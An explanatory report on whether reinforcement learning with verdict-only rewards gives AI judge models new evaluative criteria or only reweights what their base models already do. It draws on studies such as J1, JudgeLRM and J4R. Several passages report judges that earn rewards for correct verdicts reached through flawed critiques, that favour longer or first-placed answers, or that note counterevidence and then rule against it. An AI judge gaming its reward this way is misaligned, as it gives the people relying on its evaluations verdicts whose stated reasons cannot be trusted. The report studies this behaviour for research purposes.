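# Can reinforcement learning teach AI judges evaluative criteria their base model lacked?

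## What an AI judge is and what it means to lack a criterion

An AI judge is a language model that scores, ranks or accepts the outputs of a model, usually a different one. Where human graders would be too slow or expensive, developers use judges to compare chatbots, mark exam answers, check the work of software agents, and supply the reward for training other models. A judge that only checks whether an answer is correct is also called a grader or verifier.

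The first judges were general-purpose models with a grading instruction in the prompt. Many newer ones are trained further for the job, increasingly by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a number (the reward) for each output and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that received high rewards. For a judge, the reward typically depends on whether its verdict matches a known right answer. This training can raise a judge's benchmark scores considerably, but it is unclear whether it gives the judge an evaluative standard it lacked or only makes it apply the standards it already had more reliably.

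### What a judge reads and writes

The pairwise format dominates research and practice. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, write it as a mapping:

(Q, R₁, R₂) → (C, V)

The judge reads a question Q and two responses. It writes a critique C, which explains its reasoning, and then a verdict V on which response is better. In the single-answer (pointwise) format, the judge reads one response and either scores it or decides whether it passes.

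Pairwise and single-answer judges have different weaknesses. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained both kinds on the same 22,000 preference pairs, each a question with a better and a worse response. On a test set with checkable answers, their small pairwise judge reversed its verdict on 36.8% of pairs when the order of the responses was swapped. The single-answer judge of the same size scores each response separately, so order cannot affect it, but it gave both responses the same score on 9.4% of pairs.

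A judge's prompt often contains more than the question and the responses. It may include a rubric, which in *EvoRubrics* (2026) is a list of qualities, each with a weight. The judge checks the response for each quality separately, and the score is the total weight of the qualities it finds. The prompt may also include a reference answer, which helps most with factual questions where the judge's own knowledge is unreliable.

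An AI judge doesn't have to write a critique. Reward models, which are older, usually return only a number, and according to *JudgeStealer* (2026), their training data alone determines what they reward. Typed decision models, which are newer, return only a probability for each allowed verdict. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) found that judges that write explanations cost about 37 times as much. A critique does, however, let a reader see which considerations the judge raised.

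A judge's errors matter more when its output becomes the reward for another model. In one such setup, from *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), each candidate answer's reward is its average win rate against the other answers to the same prompt. The clinical agent Doctor-R1 learned from a judge that scored every turn of its consultations, partly for safety. If such a judge misses a type of error, making that error doesn't lower the agent's reward, so training doesn't discourage it.

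### What counts as having a criterion

A criterion here is a property of an answer that the judge can detect and that changes its verdict in a consistent direction, on new cases as well as old ones. A line in a rubric is not enough. If a rubric includes "Checks for drug interactions" but the judge cannot recognise an interaction, it will score that item on some other basis.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) shows one way to test whether a judge has a criterion. Ghafouri took correct records of AI agents working in a simulated hospital system and put a single error into a copy of each, such as the wrong patient, a dose ten times too high, or a skipped laboratory test. Six judges assessed the originals and the copies separately. Each judge's score was the share of pairs in which it flagged only the faulty copy, minus the share in which it flagged only the correct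 original. She also tested harmless edits, such as reordered fields, as a control for judges that react to any change.

When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records. On errors that left the final answer unchanged, they scored −0.01, meaning they could not tell the flawed records from the correct ones. Given the full record, the same judges scored 0.75 across all the errors, so they had mostly lacked evidence. Similarly, if a judge misses a drug interaction because it has not seen the patient's list of medicines, this does not show that it lacks a criterion for drug interactions.

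Whether training adds a criterion also depends on which model counts as the base. Here, "base model" means the model just before the reinforcement learning under discussion, although many researchers use the term only for a model that has been pretrained and not trained further. The J1 judges started from Llama models that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, so anything those models learned during that tuning counts as part of the base model.

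This report considers verdict rewards, which depend only on whether the judge's final choice or score matches a label. Whitehouse and colleagues give 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and train with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an algorithm that reinforces the higher-reward outputs in a group of samples. This reward does not measure the quality of the critique, so a judge that prefers the safer of two medical answers because it is shorter receives the same 1 as a judge that spotted the danger in the other answer.

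### Latent, composable and absent criteria

Suppose a patient who takes simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, asks a chatbot about a chest infection, and the chatbot recommends the antibiotic clarithromycin. Clarithromycin blocks CYP3A4, the liver enzyme that breaks down simvastatin, so simvastatin builds up in the blood and can destroy muscle tissue. An AI judge receives the whole exchange, including the patient's medicines, rates the advice as clear and well organised, and passes it.

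Perhaps the base model knows about the interaction and, if asked directly whether the two drugs are safe together, says no and explains why. But when it grades an answer, it either doesn't mention the interaction or mentions it and passes the answer anyway. A criterion that the base model holds but seldom voices or acts on is latent. Real judges do behave this way. Ghafouri read 40 explanations that ended in a "safe" verdict and found nine that acknowledged a contradiction between the agent's report and the patient's record. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before ruling on it. On most of the claims studied, they wrote down the counterevidence in their own words and then gave a verdict that contradicted it.

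Researchers measure how rare such behaviour is by sampling. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In practice p is unknown, so researchers draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems. If 2% of the judge's critiques catch the interaction, pass@1 is 2% and pass@100 is about 87%, so the judge can raise the danger even though it almost never does.

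Pass@k can easily mislead when applied to judges. Qu (2026) warns in *Primitives and Paths* that a large k rewards lucky guesses when there are few possible answers. A pairwise judge has only two, so one that flips a coin has a pass@10 of 99.9%. Pass@k is therefore evidence about a judge's criteria only if someone also checks that the successful critiques give a valid reason.

Researchers can look for a criterion that a judge never states by using a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes on its way to an output) to test what information they contain. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), a simple probe uses the activations just before a verdict to predict whether swapping the two answers would reverse it. If a probe could separate dangerous drug pairs from harmless ones inside a judge that never mentions interactions, we could reasonably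 guess that the judge has a latent criterion. We couldn't be sure, because the judge may not have used the information that the probe decoded when it made its decision, a distinction Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) stress in *Opening LLM Judges*.

A different base model might fail to flag a problem with combining simvastatin and clarithromycin when asked directly, yet answer correctly that clarithromycin blocks CYP3A4 and that CYP3A4 breaks down simvastatin. For this model, the criterion is composable, meaning that the model does not apply it but could assemble it from simpler checks it can already carry out. *How Well Do LLMs Understand Drug Mechanisms?* (Mohan and Karaletsos, 2025) addresses the familiar gap between recalling drug facts and reasoning with them. It introduces a dataset that tests the two abilities together, with questions about hypothetical changes to how a drug works. OpenAI's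 reasoning models of that year did better on it than GPT-4o.

Among real judges, the clearest composable case is detecting omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) asked judges to compare transcripts of medical consultations with the notes written from them. They scored each judge on how often it rated a flawed note below the same note without the flaw, with 0.5 as chance. Eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing fact. The researchers then split the task into listing the facts in the transcript and looking for each one in the note. On pairs held back for the final test, this raised the score on omissions to 0.79, compared with at most 0.65 for the best single-prompt judge. The models could already do both steps without retraining. However, at a tolerable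 rate of false alarms, the best method still caught only 37% of the notes with an omission.

The last case replaces clarithromycin with an antibiotic that came to market after the model's training data ended. The new drug also blocks CYP3A4, but it does not appear in the training data. The model can still name the enzyme that clears simvastatin, but it lacks the fact that the new drug blocks that enzyme. The criterion is therefore absent, meaning that the base model lacks at least one necessary check or piece of knowledge. More samples or a longer critique will still produce only guesses. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the field, describes a related risk when the judge and the model that wrote the answer come from the same family. The judge may then give high scores to errors that neither model can recognise.

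Qu makes nearly the same distinctions for reinforcement learning in general. If a model occasionally produces complete solutions, training can amplify them. If it has the component skills but almost never produces a complete solution, the problem is composition. If it lacks some of the components, the problem is acquisition. Qu tests each component separately and takes the lowest success rate as the model's coverage. If the judge is right about clarithromycin's effect 95% of the time and about simvastatin's enzyme 40% of the time, its coverage is 0.40.

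The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. No finite number of samples can distinguish a critique the model would never write from one it writes once in a million attempts, so "latent" shades into "composable". The model may also fail a component question because the question was badly worded, which makes absence hard to prove. The new antibiotic is a convenient example because its launch date settles whether the criterion was absent, but most candidates for an absent criterion have no such date.

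### What a rise in accuracy leaves open

Suppose reinforcement learning raises a judge's accuracy on medical answers from 60% to 75%. The judge may have started mentioning drug interactions it already knew, learned to work out interactions from what each drug does, or learned a new fact about a drug. It may also have stopped favouring whichever answer comes first, a change that involves no medical criterion. Any of these changes could produce the same increase in accuracy.

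That last possibility can account for a large gain in a judge's score. Suppose a judge can identify the better answer in half of all pairs and picks the first answer in the rest. If the order is shuffled, it is right 75% of the time. Many benchmarks use a stricter measure that counts a pair only if the verdict is right in both orders, and on that measure the judge scores 50%. Now suppose it decides the remaining pairs by an irrelevant rule that ignores order, such as preferring the answer with more commas. It is still right 75% of the time in either order, but its strict score also rises to 75%, even though it has learned nothing about quality.

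The J1 results show something similar. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs, the small Llama base model was right 67.4% of the time with the responses in one order and 42.3% in the other, and right in both orders on 32.3% of pairs. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a version that was rewarded only when it was right in both orders. The share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders rose by 13 points, to 45.4%, while its average accuracy over the two orders rose by less than 4 points. The judge did improve, but much of the 13-point gain came from greater consistency.

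How much room this leaves depends on the base model. Lukassen and colleagues swapped the order of the answers shown to five language-model judges from 2026 and found that at most 6 verdicts in 100 changed beyond what chance would explain, compared with 37 and 21 for two judges from 2024. However, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that a swap reversed between 24% and 53% of forced choices, depending on the judge. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares 21 judges and finds the strongest preference for a position among small, cheap models. Researchers who train judges often start from small models, so they need to rule out this explanation more often than results from the newest large models would suggest.

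The explanations predict different results on cases the training did not cover. A judge that has started to express a latent criterion should improve on every interaction its base model had learned, even those absent from training. One that has learned to combine drug effects should also catch drug pairs whose interaction its base model could not state, provided it has learned what each drug does. A judge that has only learned that answers recommending the new antibiotic to simvastatin patients tend to lose will correctly reject those answers but may still approve the same antibiotic alongside another medicine that CYP3A4 clears. If the judge improved because it stopped favoring the first answer, the gain should be just as large on answer pairs unrelated to drugs.

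Whitehouse and colleagues report that their trained judges learn to outline evaluation criteria in their critiques. This does not show whether the base model could already apply those criteria, or whether the criteria affect the verdict. The evidence must show whether a judge trained on verdict rewards alone responds to a property that its base model could not detect, or could detect only in pieces, and whether it still responds when the case is unlike anything in its training.

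## How reinforcement learning trains a judge from its verdicts

Whatever a verdict reward teaches a judge about drug interactions, or any other property of an answer, can reach the critique only through the verdict. How much can reach it depends on the details of the update.

### One training step

For the simvastatin patient, a training example might contain the patient's question, one response that recommends clarithromycin, another that recommends amoxicillin, and a label marking the second as better, with no reason given. The judge writes several outputs, each with a critique and a verdict. The outputs differ because the model draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random from its predicted probabilities. A short program compares each verdict with the label and assigns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

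GRPO then turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse an output did than the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of output i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the whole group. Suppose the judge writes eight outputs and six reach the correct verdict. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.433. Each correct output has an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = +0.577, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 = −1.732. The advantages sum to zero, so the two wrong outputs carry as much total weight in the update as the six correct ones.

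The update changes the model's weights to make tokens in outputs with a positive advantage more likely and tokens in outputs with a negative advantage less likely. Every token in an output gets the same advantage. If one of the six critiques with correct verdicts warns that clarithromycin raises simvastatin levels and another praises the friendlier tone of the amoxicillin answer, both get an advantage of +0.577.

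Two mechanisms keep the judge from changing too fast. The algorithm stops pushing a token's probability in the favoured direction once it has shifted by more than a set fraction, and a penalty grows as the judge drifts away from a reference model, usually the base model. Whitehouse and colleagues used a small penalty for their 8-billion-parameter J1 judge but none for the 70-billion-parameter one, to encourage exploration.

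If all eight verdicts agree, every reward equals the mean, so the verdict reward produces no update. This happens on pairs the judge always gets right and on pairs it always gets wrong.

### Why guessing earns a reward

In mathematics, that last property protects the training signal. A model that cannot solve a problem with a three-digit answer will almost never guess the answer. When all eight attempts earn 0, all the advantages are 0, so the model learns nothing from the problem, but it doesn't learn anything false either.

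A judge that cannot tell two responses apart still picks the right one half the time. If it guesses eight times, all eight verdicts agree in only 2 of 256 cases, so more than 99% of such pairs produce an update. When the group splits evenly, the four outputs that guessed correctly get +1 each, and whatever reasons they gave become more likely.

When a reason is unrelated to the labels, it leads to the wrong verdict as often as the right one, so these pushes roughly cancel over many pairs and add little but noise. A reason that is irrelevant to quality but correlates with the labels is a more serious problem. If the longer response is the better one in 60% of the training pairs, critiques that praise detail will be right more often than chance, and training will steadily strengthen them.

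In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a correct verdict comes with a flawed critique. They used HelpSteer3, a set of response pairs for which human annotators recorded their preferences and reasons, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each judge's critique with the human one. The critique was flawed in 26% of correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% from RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter judge trained with reinforcement learning. On mathematics problems, the same models almost never reached a correct answer through invalid reasoning.

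In one example, the judge compared two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It rated both as factually correct and chose the first for its structure. The human annotator also preferred the first, but because the second contained historical errors.

The percentages may be somewhat high, since a judge can have a good reason that the annotator didn't write down. Wang and colleagues checked the method on 49 critiques they had labelled by hand, and the version that compares only the main arguments agreed with their labels on 45. They also found that a wrong verdict almost always came with a flawed critique. A GRPO update therefore mostly penalizes bad reasoning, but it rewards both good and bad reasoning. At RM-R1's rate, two or three of the six correct outputs in the worked example would be reinforced despite flawed reasoning.

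People who train models on mathematics often delete true-or-false and multiple-choice questions because they are easy to guess, or rewrite them so that the model must supply the answer. Neither fix works for a pairwise judge, whose task is always to choose between two responses. Scoring responses one at a time doesn't help much if the labels are still pairwise. Whitehouse and colleagues trained their single-response judge with a reward of 1 whenever its two separate scores put the better response ahead, which random scores would also do nearly half the time. Their stricter reward requires a correct verdict in both orders, which cuts the success rate of independent guesses to a quarter. A judge that always picks the first response never earns this reward, but one that always picks the longer response earns it as often as before.

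Verdict rewards improve judges despite this noise. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on verdicts alone, and its average accuracy over seven preference tests rose from 52.1% to 61.6%. But its critiques were repetitive and relied on stock praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear". They used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 4,436 for a version that was also rewarded for matching human critiques. *RightDiff* (2026) cites recent studies that also found that accurate verdicts do not guarantee faithful evaluation.

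### What happens to a criterion the judge rarely mentions

Now suppose the judge has a latent criterion for drug interactions and voices it in one critique in 1,000. When it does, its verdict is right 95% of the time. Otherwise it guesses and is right 50% of the time. The average reward is then almost exactly 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so a right verdict has an advantage of about +1 and a wrong one about −1. The expected advantage of a critique that voices the criterion is

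0.95 × (+1) + 0.05 × (−1) = +0.9

(In a group of only eight, the critique's own reward shifts the group average, so the figure is closer to +0.84.) All the other critiques average about zero. So each time the judge happens to mention the interaction, the update strongly reinforces doing so, and the more often the judge mentions it, the more chances there are for reinforcement.

The first few samples are hard to get. If one critique in a thousand states the criterion, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one that does is 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%. Whitehouse and colleagues drew five outputs per prompt, which lowers the chance to 0.5%. Their data has 22,000 pairs, each shown in both orders, so one pass produces about 220,000 critiques. About 220 of these would state the criterion if it were relevant to every pair, but only about two would if just one pair in a hundred involved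 medicines.

More common habits also affect the same update. Suppose half the critiques favour the longer response and are right 60% of the time, while nearly all the rest are guesses. The length critiques have an average advantage of only about +0.1, compared with about +0.8 for the drug critiques, but there are 500 times as many of them, so their combined effect on the update is about 60 times as large. A rare criterion can still become dominant eventually, because its samples have a higher average advantage, but training may finish first.

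Training does not directly reinforce a criterion that the judge never mentions in its critiques, however useful it would be. But all critiques come from the same weights, so rewarding a critique that checks a drug's dose might also make the judge more likely to check what else the patient takes.

Training can also work through the verdict itself, which gets the same advantage as the rest of the output. With only two possible verdicts, the judge will often sample the right one. If something in the model's activations distinguishes dangerous drug pairs from safe ones, training could strengthen its influence on the verdict even though the judge never mentions it in a critique. This works best when the critique leaves the choice open. Once the judge has written that the second answer is better, the matching verdict is nearly certain, and reinforcing a nearly certain token hardly changes the weights.

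Sampling a larger group of outputs for each pair makes a rare critique more likely to appear. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *J4R*, trained a judge with groups of 32, which would include a one-in-1,000 critique about 3% of the time. On their own test of reasoning problems, accuracy was about 41% with groups of 16 and 24, rose to 45% with groups of 32, and did not improve further with groups of 64. If rare critiques were driving the improvement, it might have continued at 64, although a single comparison on one test is weak evidence.

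### JudgeLRM, J1 and J4R

Three projects show what this training achieves in practice. *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained two small Qwen2.5 models, which Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions, on 100,000 response pairs that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10. Each judge also scores both responses. It earns 2 points for ranking them in the same order as GPT-4 and loses 1.5 otherwise. It can earn up to 1 more point for matching GPT-4's scores, 1 for correct formatting, and 0.2 for separating the responses by at least as much as GPT-4 did, even if it exaggerates the gap. Without the rewards for matching scores and for the size of the gap, the larger judge's agreement with human labels fell only from 78.3% to 75.8%, so most of the gain comes from getting the order right.

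Whitehouse and colleagues constructed J1's training pairs so that the better response was known in advance. About 17,000 of the pairs start from real user questions. A language model produced the worse response by altering the question slightly and then answering the altered version well. The other 5,000 pairs are mathematics problems with one correct and one incorrect solution. Training on these labels rewards a judge for noticing that a response answers the wrong question or reaches the wrong result. Drug safety would seldom determine which response is better, so even a judge that regularly raised it would gain little from doing so.

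Xu and colleagues, at Salesforce, also paired correct with incorrect solutions, using 10,000 pairs from mathematics and logical reading problems. Their main change was to the GRPO group. They showed the judge each pair in both orders and sampled 16 outputs for each order. They then added two advantages for each output, one relative to all 32 outputs and one relative to the 16 in the same order. The combined group helps correct a judge that always picks the first answer, which is always right in one order and always wrong in the other. If each order were a separate group, all the outputs in a group would get the same reward and there would be no update. In the combined group, outputs from the first order get an advantage of +1 and those from the second get −1, so the update discourages the habit.

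| Judge | Base model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLRM-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | PandaLM (agreement with human labels) | 64.0% | 78.3% |
| J1-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | PPE Correctness (one order) | 54.7% | 59.2% |
| J1-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | PPE Correctness (one order) | 65.7% | 72.9% |
| J1-Qwen-32B | Qwen3-32B | PPE Correctness (one order) | 66.5% | 74.6% |
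| J4R-Qwen-Inst-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | JudgeBench (right in both orders) | 38.9% | 52.3% |
| J4R-CJ-7B | CompassJudger-7B | JudgeBench (right in both orders) | 49.1% | 56.9% |

All six judges improved, but some of the gains have little to do with recognising which answer is better. Human annotators rated about a tenth of the pairs in the PandaLM test as ties. When Chen and colleagues removed those pairs and counted any tie from the judge as a vote for the first answer, JudgeLRM-7B's gain shrank from 14 points to 9.

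The gain in the last row of the table is much smaller when accuracy is averaged over the two orders. CompassJudger-7B, which was already a specialised judge before this training, chose the same response in both orders on 68.9% of JudgeBench pairs, and J4R did so on 81.1%. Assuming that every verdict picks one of the two responses, a judge that switches its choice when the order changes is right in exactly one order. Average accuracy is therefore the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders plus half the share on which the judge switched. It rose by 1.6 points, from 64.7% before training to 66.3% after, while the headline figure rose by 7.7. On the reasoning test that Xu and colleagues built, the same calculation gives a rise of 1.4 points. The share of JudgeBench pairs on which the judge picked the wrong response in both orders rose from 19.7% to 24.3%.

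Xu and colleagues set out to improve consistency, and much of the reported gain came from it, as with the small J1 judge. The new verdicts were only slightly more likely to be right.

### Were the judges' habits new?

The strongest suggestion that training added criteria comes from J1's critiques. According to Whitehouse and colleagues, J1 learned to outline evaluation criteria, write its own reference answers, correct its first impressions and give feedback on weak responses. In one example, J1 compares two solutions to a problem about the sums of all two-element subsets of the numbers 1 to 6. It works out the answer itself, 105, then confirms that the first solution reaches it and finds the addition error in the second.

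The training prompt already called for much of this. It instructs the judge to include "your evaluation criteria for a high-quality response", a detailed comparison and, where helpful, a reference answer. An alternative prompt, which has the judge plan its evaluation and then carry it out, gave nearly the same average accuracy (62.1% against 61.8%). Self-correction and feedback are better candidates for habits that emerged in training, because the main prompt doesn't include instructions for them. But a few selected critiques can't show how often the judge does either, or how often its base model already did.

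JudgeLRM raises the same doubt. Chen and colleagues call behaviours such as verification and double-checking emergent, and illustrate them with a critique of two sets of notes on American history. The judge objects that one set dates the country's founding to 1775 instead of 1776. But its prompt had named accuracy as a criterion, along with helpfulness, relevance and level of detail, and the base model very likely knew the date. For contrast, they print the response of a version they fine-tuned on GPT-4's judgments, which gives both sets 5 out of 10 with a brief explanation. Because this compares two ways of training the same model, it can't show that the untrained model would have missed the error.

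Giving the base model the same prompt as the trained judge and counting how often its critiques contain the habits in question would help settle whether training added them. Xu and colleagues come closest to this comparison. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with their own judging prompt, and it scored 38.9% on JudgeBench, against 52.3% for the judge trained from it. The prompt alone therefore doesn't explain the gain. But they compared verdicts rather than critiques, and the trained judge could have scored higher by more consistently applying criteria that both versions mention.

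The other comparison is with the base model's majority vote. If a judge is right 60% of the time on some pair and its samples are independent, the majority of 33 verdicts will be right about 88% of the time without any training. A trained judge that had only learned to give its base model's most frequent verdict would show a similar rise in accuracy. If the trained judge beats the vote on new pairs, it must be doing more than that.

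The voting results for J1 and J4R come from judges that were already trained. Taking 30 votes per pair raised J4R-CJ-7B from 56.9% to 64.9% on JudgeBench. When Whitehouse and colleagues averaged 32 scores per response from their 70-billion-parameter single-answer judge, its accuracy on PPE Correctness rose from 65.0% to 74.8%, partly because averaged scores rarely tie. Training improved the corresponding pairwise judges by about as much, so voting with a base model could plausibly match much of the improvement credited to reinforcement learning.

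## Evidence that reinforcement learning reweights existing behaviour

The penalty that keeps a judge close to its reference model also determines, in theory, what training can do to it. Suppose the objective is the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the base model's. For a prompt x, the best possible policy, meaning the best assignment of probabilities to outputs y, is

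π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π₀ is the base model, r is the reward, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any policy π, the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* scores higher than every other policy.

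For a mathematics problem with β = 0.1 and rewards of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, training multiplies a correct solution's probability by exp(10), or about 22,000, before rescaling. If the base model produces a correct solution with probability 0.001, the new probability is 22.03 / (22.03 + 0.999), or about 0.96. A solution with probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward, so this kind of training only reweights existing outputs, making them more or less likely.

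The effect is weaker for a judge, because guesses are also rewarded when they happen to be right. The judge described earlier mentions drug interactions in one critique in 1,000 and is then right 95% of the time, but otherwise guesses. If training can change how often it writes each kind of critique but can't improve its guesses, the rewards in the formula are the averages, 0.95 and 0.5. The drug critique then becomes exp(4.5), or about 90, times more likely relative to the others, but its share rises from 0.1% to only about 8%. Halving β raises that share to 89%, and with no penalty the best policy always mentions the interaction. Rewarding correct verdicts could therefore make a judge use a latent criterion every time, but a penalty that hardly matters in mathematics could prevent this.

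### How much the zero rules out

Language models turn scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which gives every token a positive probability, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?*. Almost any text is therefore possible in principle, including a correct warning about a drug the model has never encountered. In practice, though, training can only reward outputs that are sampled. One pass through J1's data produces about 220,000 critiques, so a critique with a probability of one in a million would probably not be among them.

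A finite number of samples also cannot prove that a base model never solves a problem. If 8,192 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.037%, the 95% confidence bound that Wu and colleagues calculate. With β = 0.1, the formula would raise that rate to about 89%. Reweighting alone could therefore explain why a trained model reliably solves a problem that its base model failed thousands of times.

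### What repeated sampling shows

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) began the current debate by asking, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, whether trained models can solve problems that their base models can't. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. When the researchers trained a model themselves, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

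The curves can cross because training pushes success rates towards the extremes, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 2%, while its trained version solves the first in 90% and never solves the second. The trained model's average pass@1 is 45%, against 11% for the base model. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only one of the two.

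Some of the base model's successes after many attempts could be lucky answers, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model answered 25 questions correctly in fewer than 5% of attempts. For 24 of those questions, the reasoning was correct throughout in at least one attempt. They also measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's solutions, and found that these solutions resembled the ones the base model was already most likely to write. That test used only two competition problems, so it is weaker evidence than the curves.

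For each question, Wu and colleagues checked whether each model ever produced a correct answer. They drew up to 8,192 samples per mathematics question and usually 1,024 or 2,048 per question in other subjects.

| Trained model | Both models succeed | Only the base model succeeds | Only the trained model succeeds | Neither succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 175 | 48 | 793 |
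| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 86 | 26 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 56 | 28 | 605 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 23 | 8 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 23 | 16 | 437 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained, although the gap in the last row is small enough to be due to chance. Training helped mostly on questions that both the base and trained models could solve. On a hard graph-colouring task, an earlier version of ProRL solved 96% of questions on the first attempt, compared with 12% for its base model, but both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts.

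The gains don't prove that reinforcement learning created a new ability. On another graph-colouring task, the ProRL-trained model succeeded at the first attempt 88% of the time, while the base model never did. With 4,096 attempts, however, the base model reached 90%. It had reached only 2% after eight attempts, so the ability would have looked new if the researchers had stopped there.

The losses are harder to reconcile with the formula. Ideal reweighting never reduces the total probability of correct outputs, so it can't lower pass@k at any k. Real training can lower it because the same weights handle every question, and an update that helps with one question can hurt performance on another. Further training doesn't always cause such losses, however. Wu and colleagues used the same base model and dataset to compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns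 to imitate worked solutions. On Minerva, reinforcement learning scored higher than supervised fine-tuning with one attempt (40.8% to 36.0%) but lower with 256 (55.2% to 66.9%).

On some tasks, high-k performance rises after reinforcement learning, and Wang, Li and their co-authors argue that more reliable single steps can make long solutions achievable for the first time. The curves from mathematics and code therefore show what training has usually done, mostly in models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, not the limit of what it can do.

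### Reproducing the gains from the base model

If reinforcement learning mainly reweights existing behaviour, the base model should be able to produce similar results without further training. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by changing only how they drew solutions from the model. Their method raises the probability of each complete solution to the fourth power, so a solution that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Doing this exactly would require scoring every possible solution, so the algorithm approximates it. It writes part of a solution, returns to a random point and rewrites from there. It then keeps or discards the new version based on how probable the base model makes the old and new versions, without checking whether either answer is correct.

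On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 74.8% with the new method and 78.5% after GRPO training. On programming problems, which the GRPO training had not covered, the new method scored 57.3% and the trained model 53.7%. The new method also kept the base model's success rate at high k, but it uses about nine times as many tokens per answer. Lowering the temperature, which makes each choice of token more predictable, achieved much of the improvement with less computation, raising the MATH500 score to 69.0%.

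This works in mathematics because solutions that the base model considers highly probable tend to be correct. A judge's most probable critique, however, may be the one that praises the clearer answer. Sharpening that judge would make a drug warning with a probability of 0.1% even rarer. The method can reproduce the part of a judge's improvement that comes from consistency, as majority voting can, but improvement that comes from voicing a rare criterion would need some signal about which verdicts are right.

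In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) sorted the sentences in trained models' reasoning into between 5 and 15 types per model, based on the models' activations. For each type they found a steering vector, a pattern that makes the base model more likely to write that type of sentence when added to its activations. The base model then wrote solutions, and wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the researchers used the trained model's activations to choose a vector to add.

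For four models trained with reinforcement learning, this hybrid recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap between base and trained model, although it steered only about 5–12% of the tokens. The largest base model scored 69.5% on GSM8K, its hybrid 95.5% and the trained model 97.2%. On MATH500, the same hybrid recovered only 60% of the gap. When the researchers applied vectors of randomly chosen types in two of the hybrids, recovery fell to 20–28%. For models that had learned by imitating a stronger model's solutions, the full method recovered 11% of the gap on average. This suggests that imitation had taught them ways of reasoning their base models lacked.

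The hybrid still relied on the trained model, because the researchers fitted the vectors to that model's token choices and had to run it alongside the base model to decide when to use them. But a handful of vectors can't contain the solutions to hundreds of problems, so most of the skill must have come from the base model. On its own, the base model failed to use that skill at the right times, just as a judge with a latent criterion fails to apply it when it is relevant.

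### Why some rewarded answers are never learned

Models trained with reinforcement learning stay close to their base models. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to primacy bias, a network's tendency to keep relying on whatever it learned first. The researchers estimated each trained model's outputs by extrapolating from its base model, as if each weight change had the same proportional effect throughout training as at the start. For four models trained with reinforcement learning, the estimates nearly matched the real outputs, with KL divergences between 0.04 and 0.13. For two models trained on worked examples, the divergences were 12.7 and 17.9. Reinforcement learning seems mostly to adjust how strongly a model uses features it already computes.

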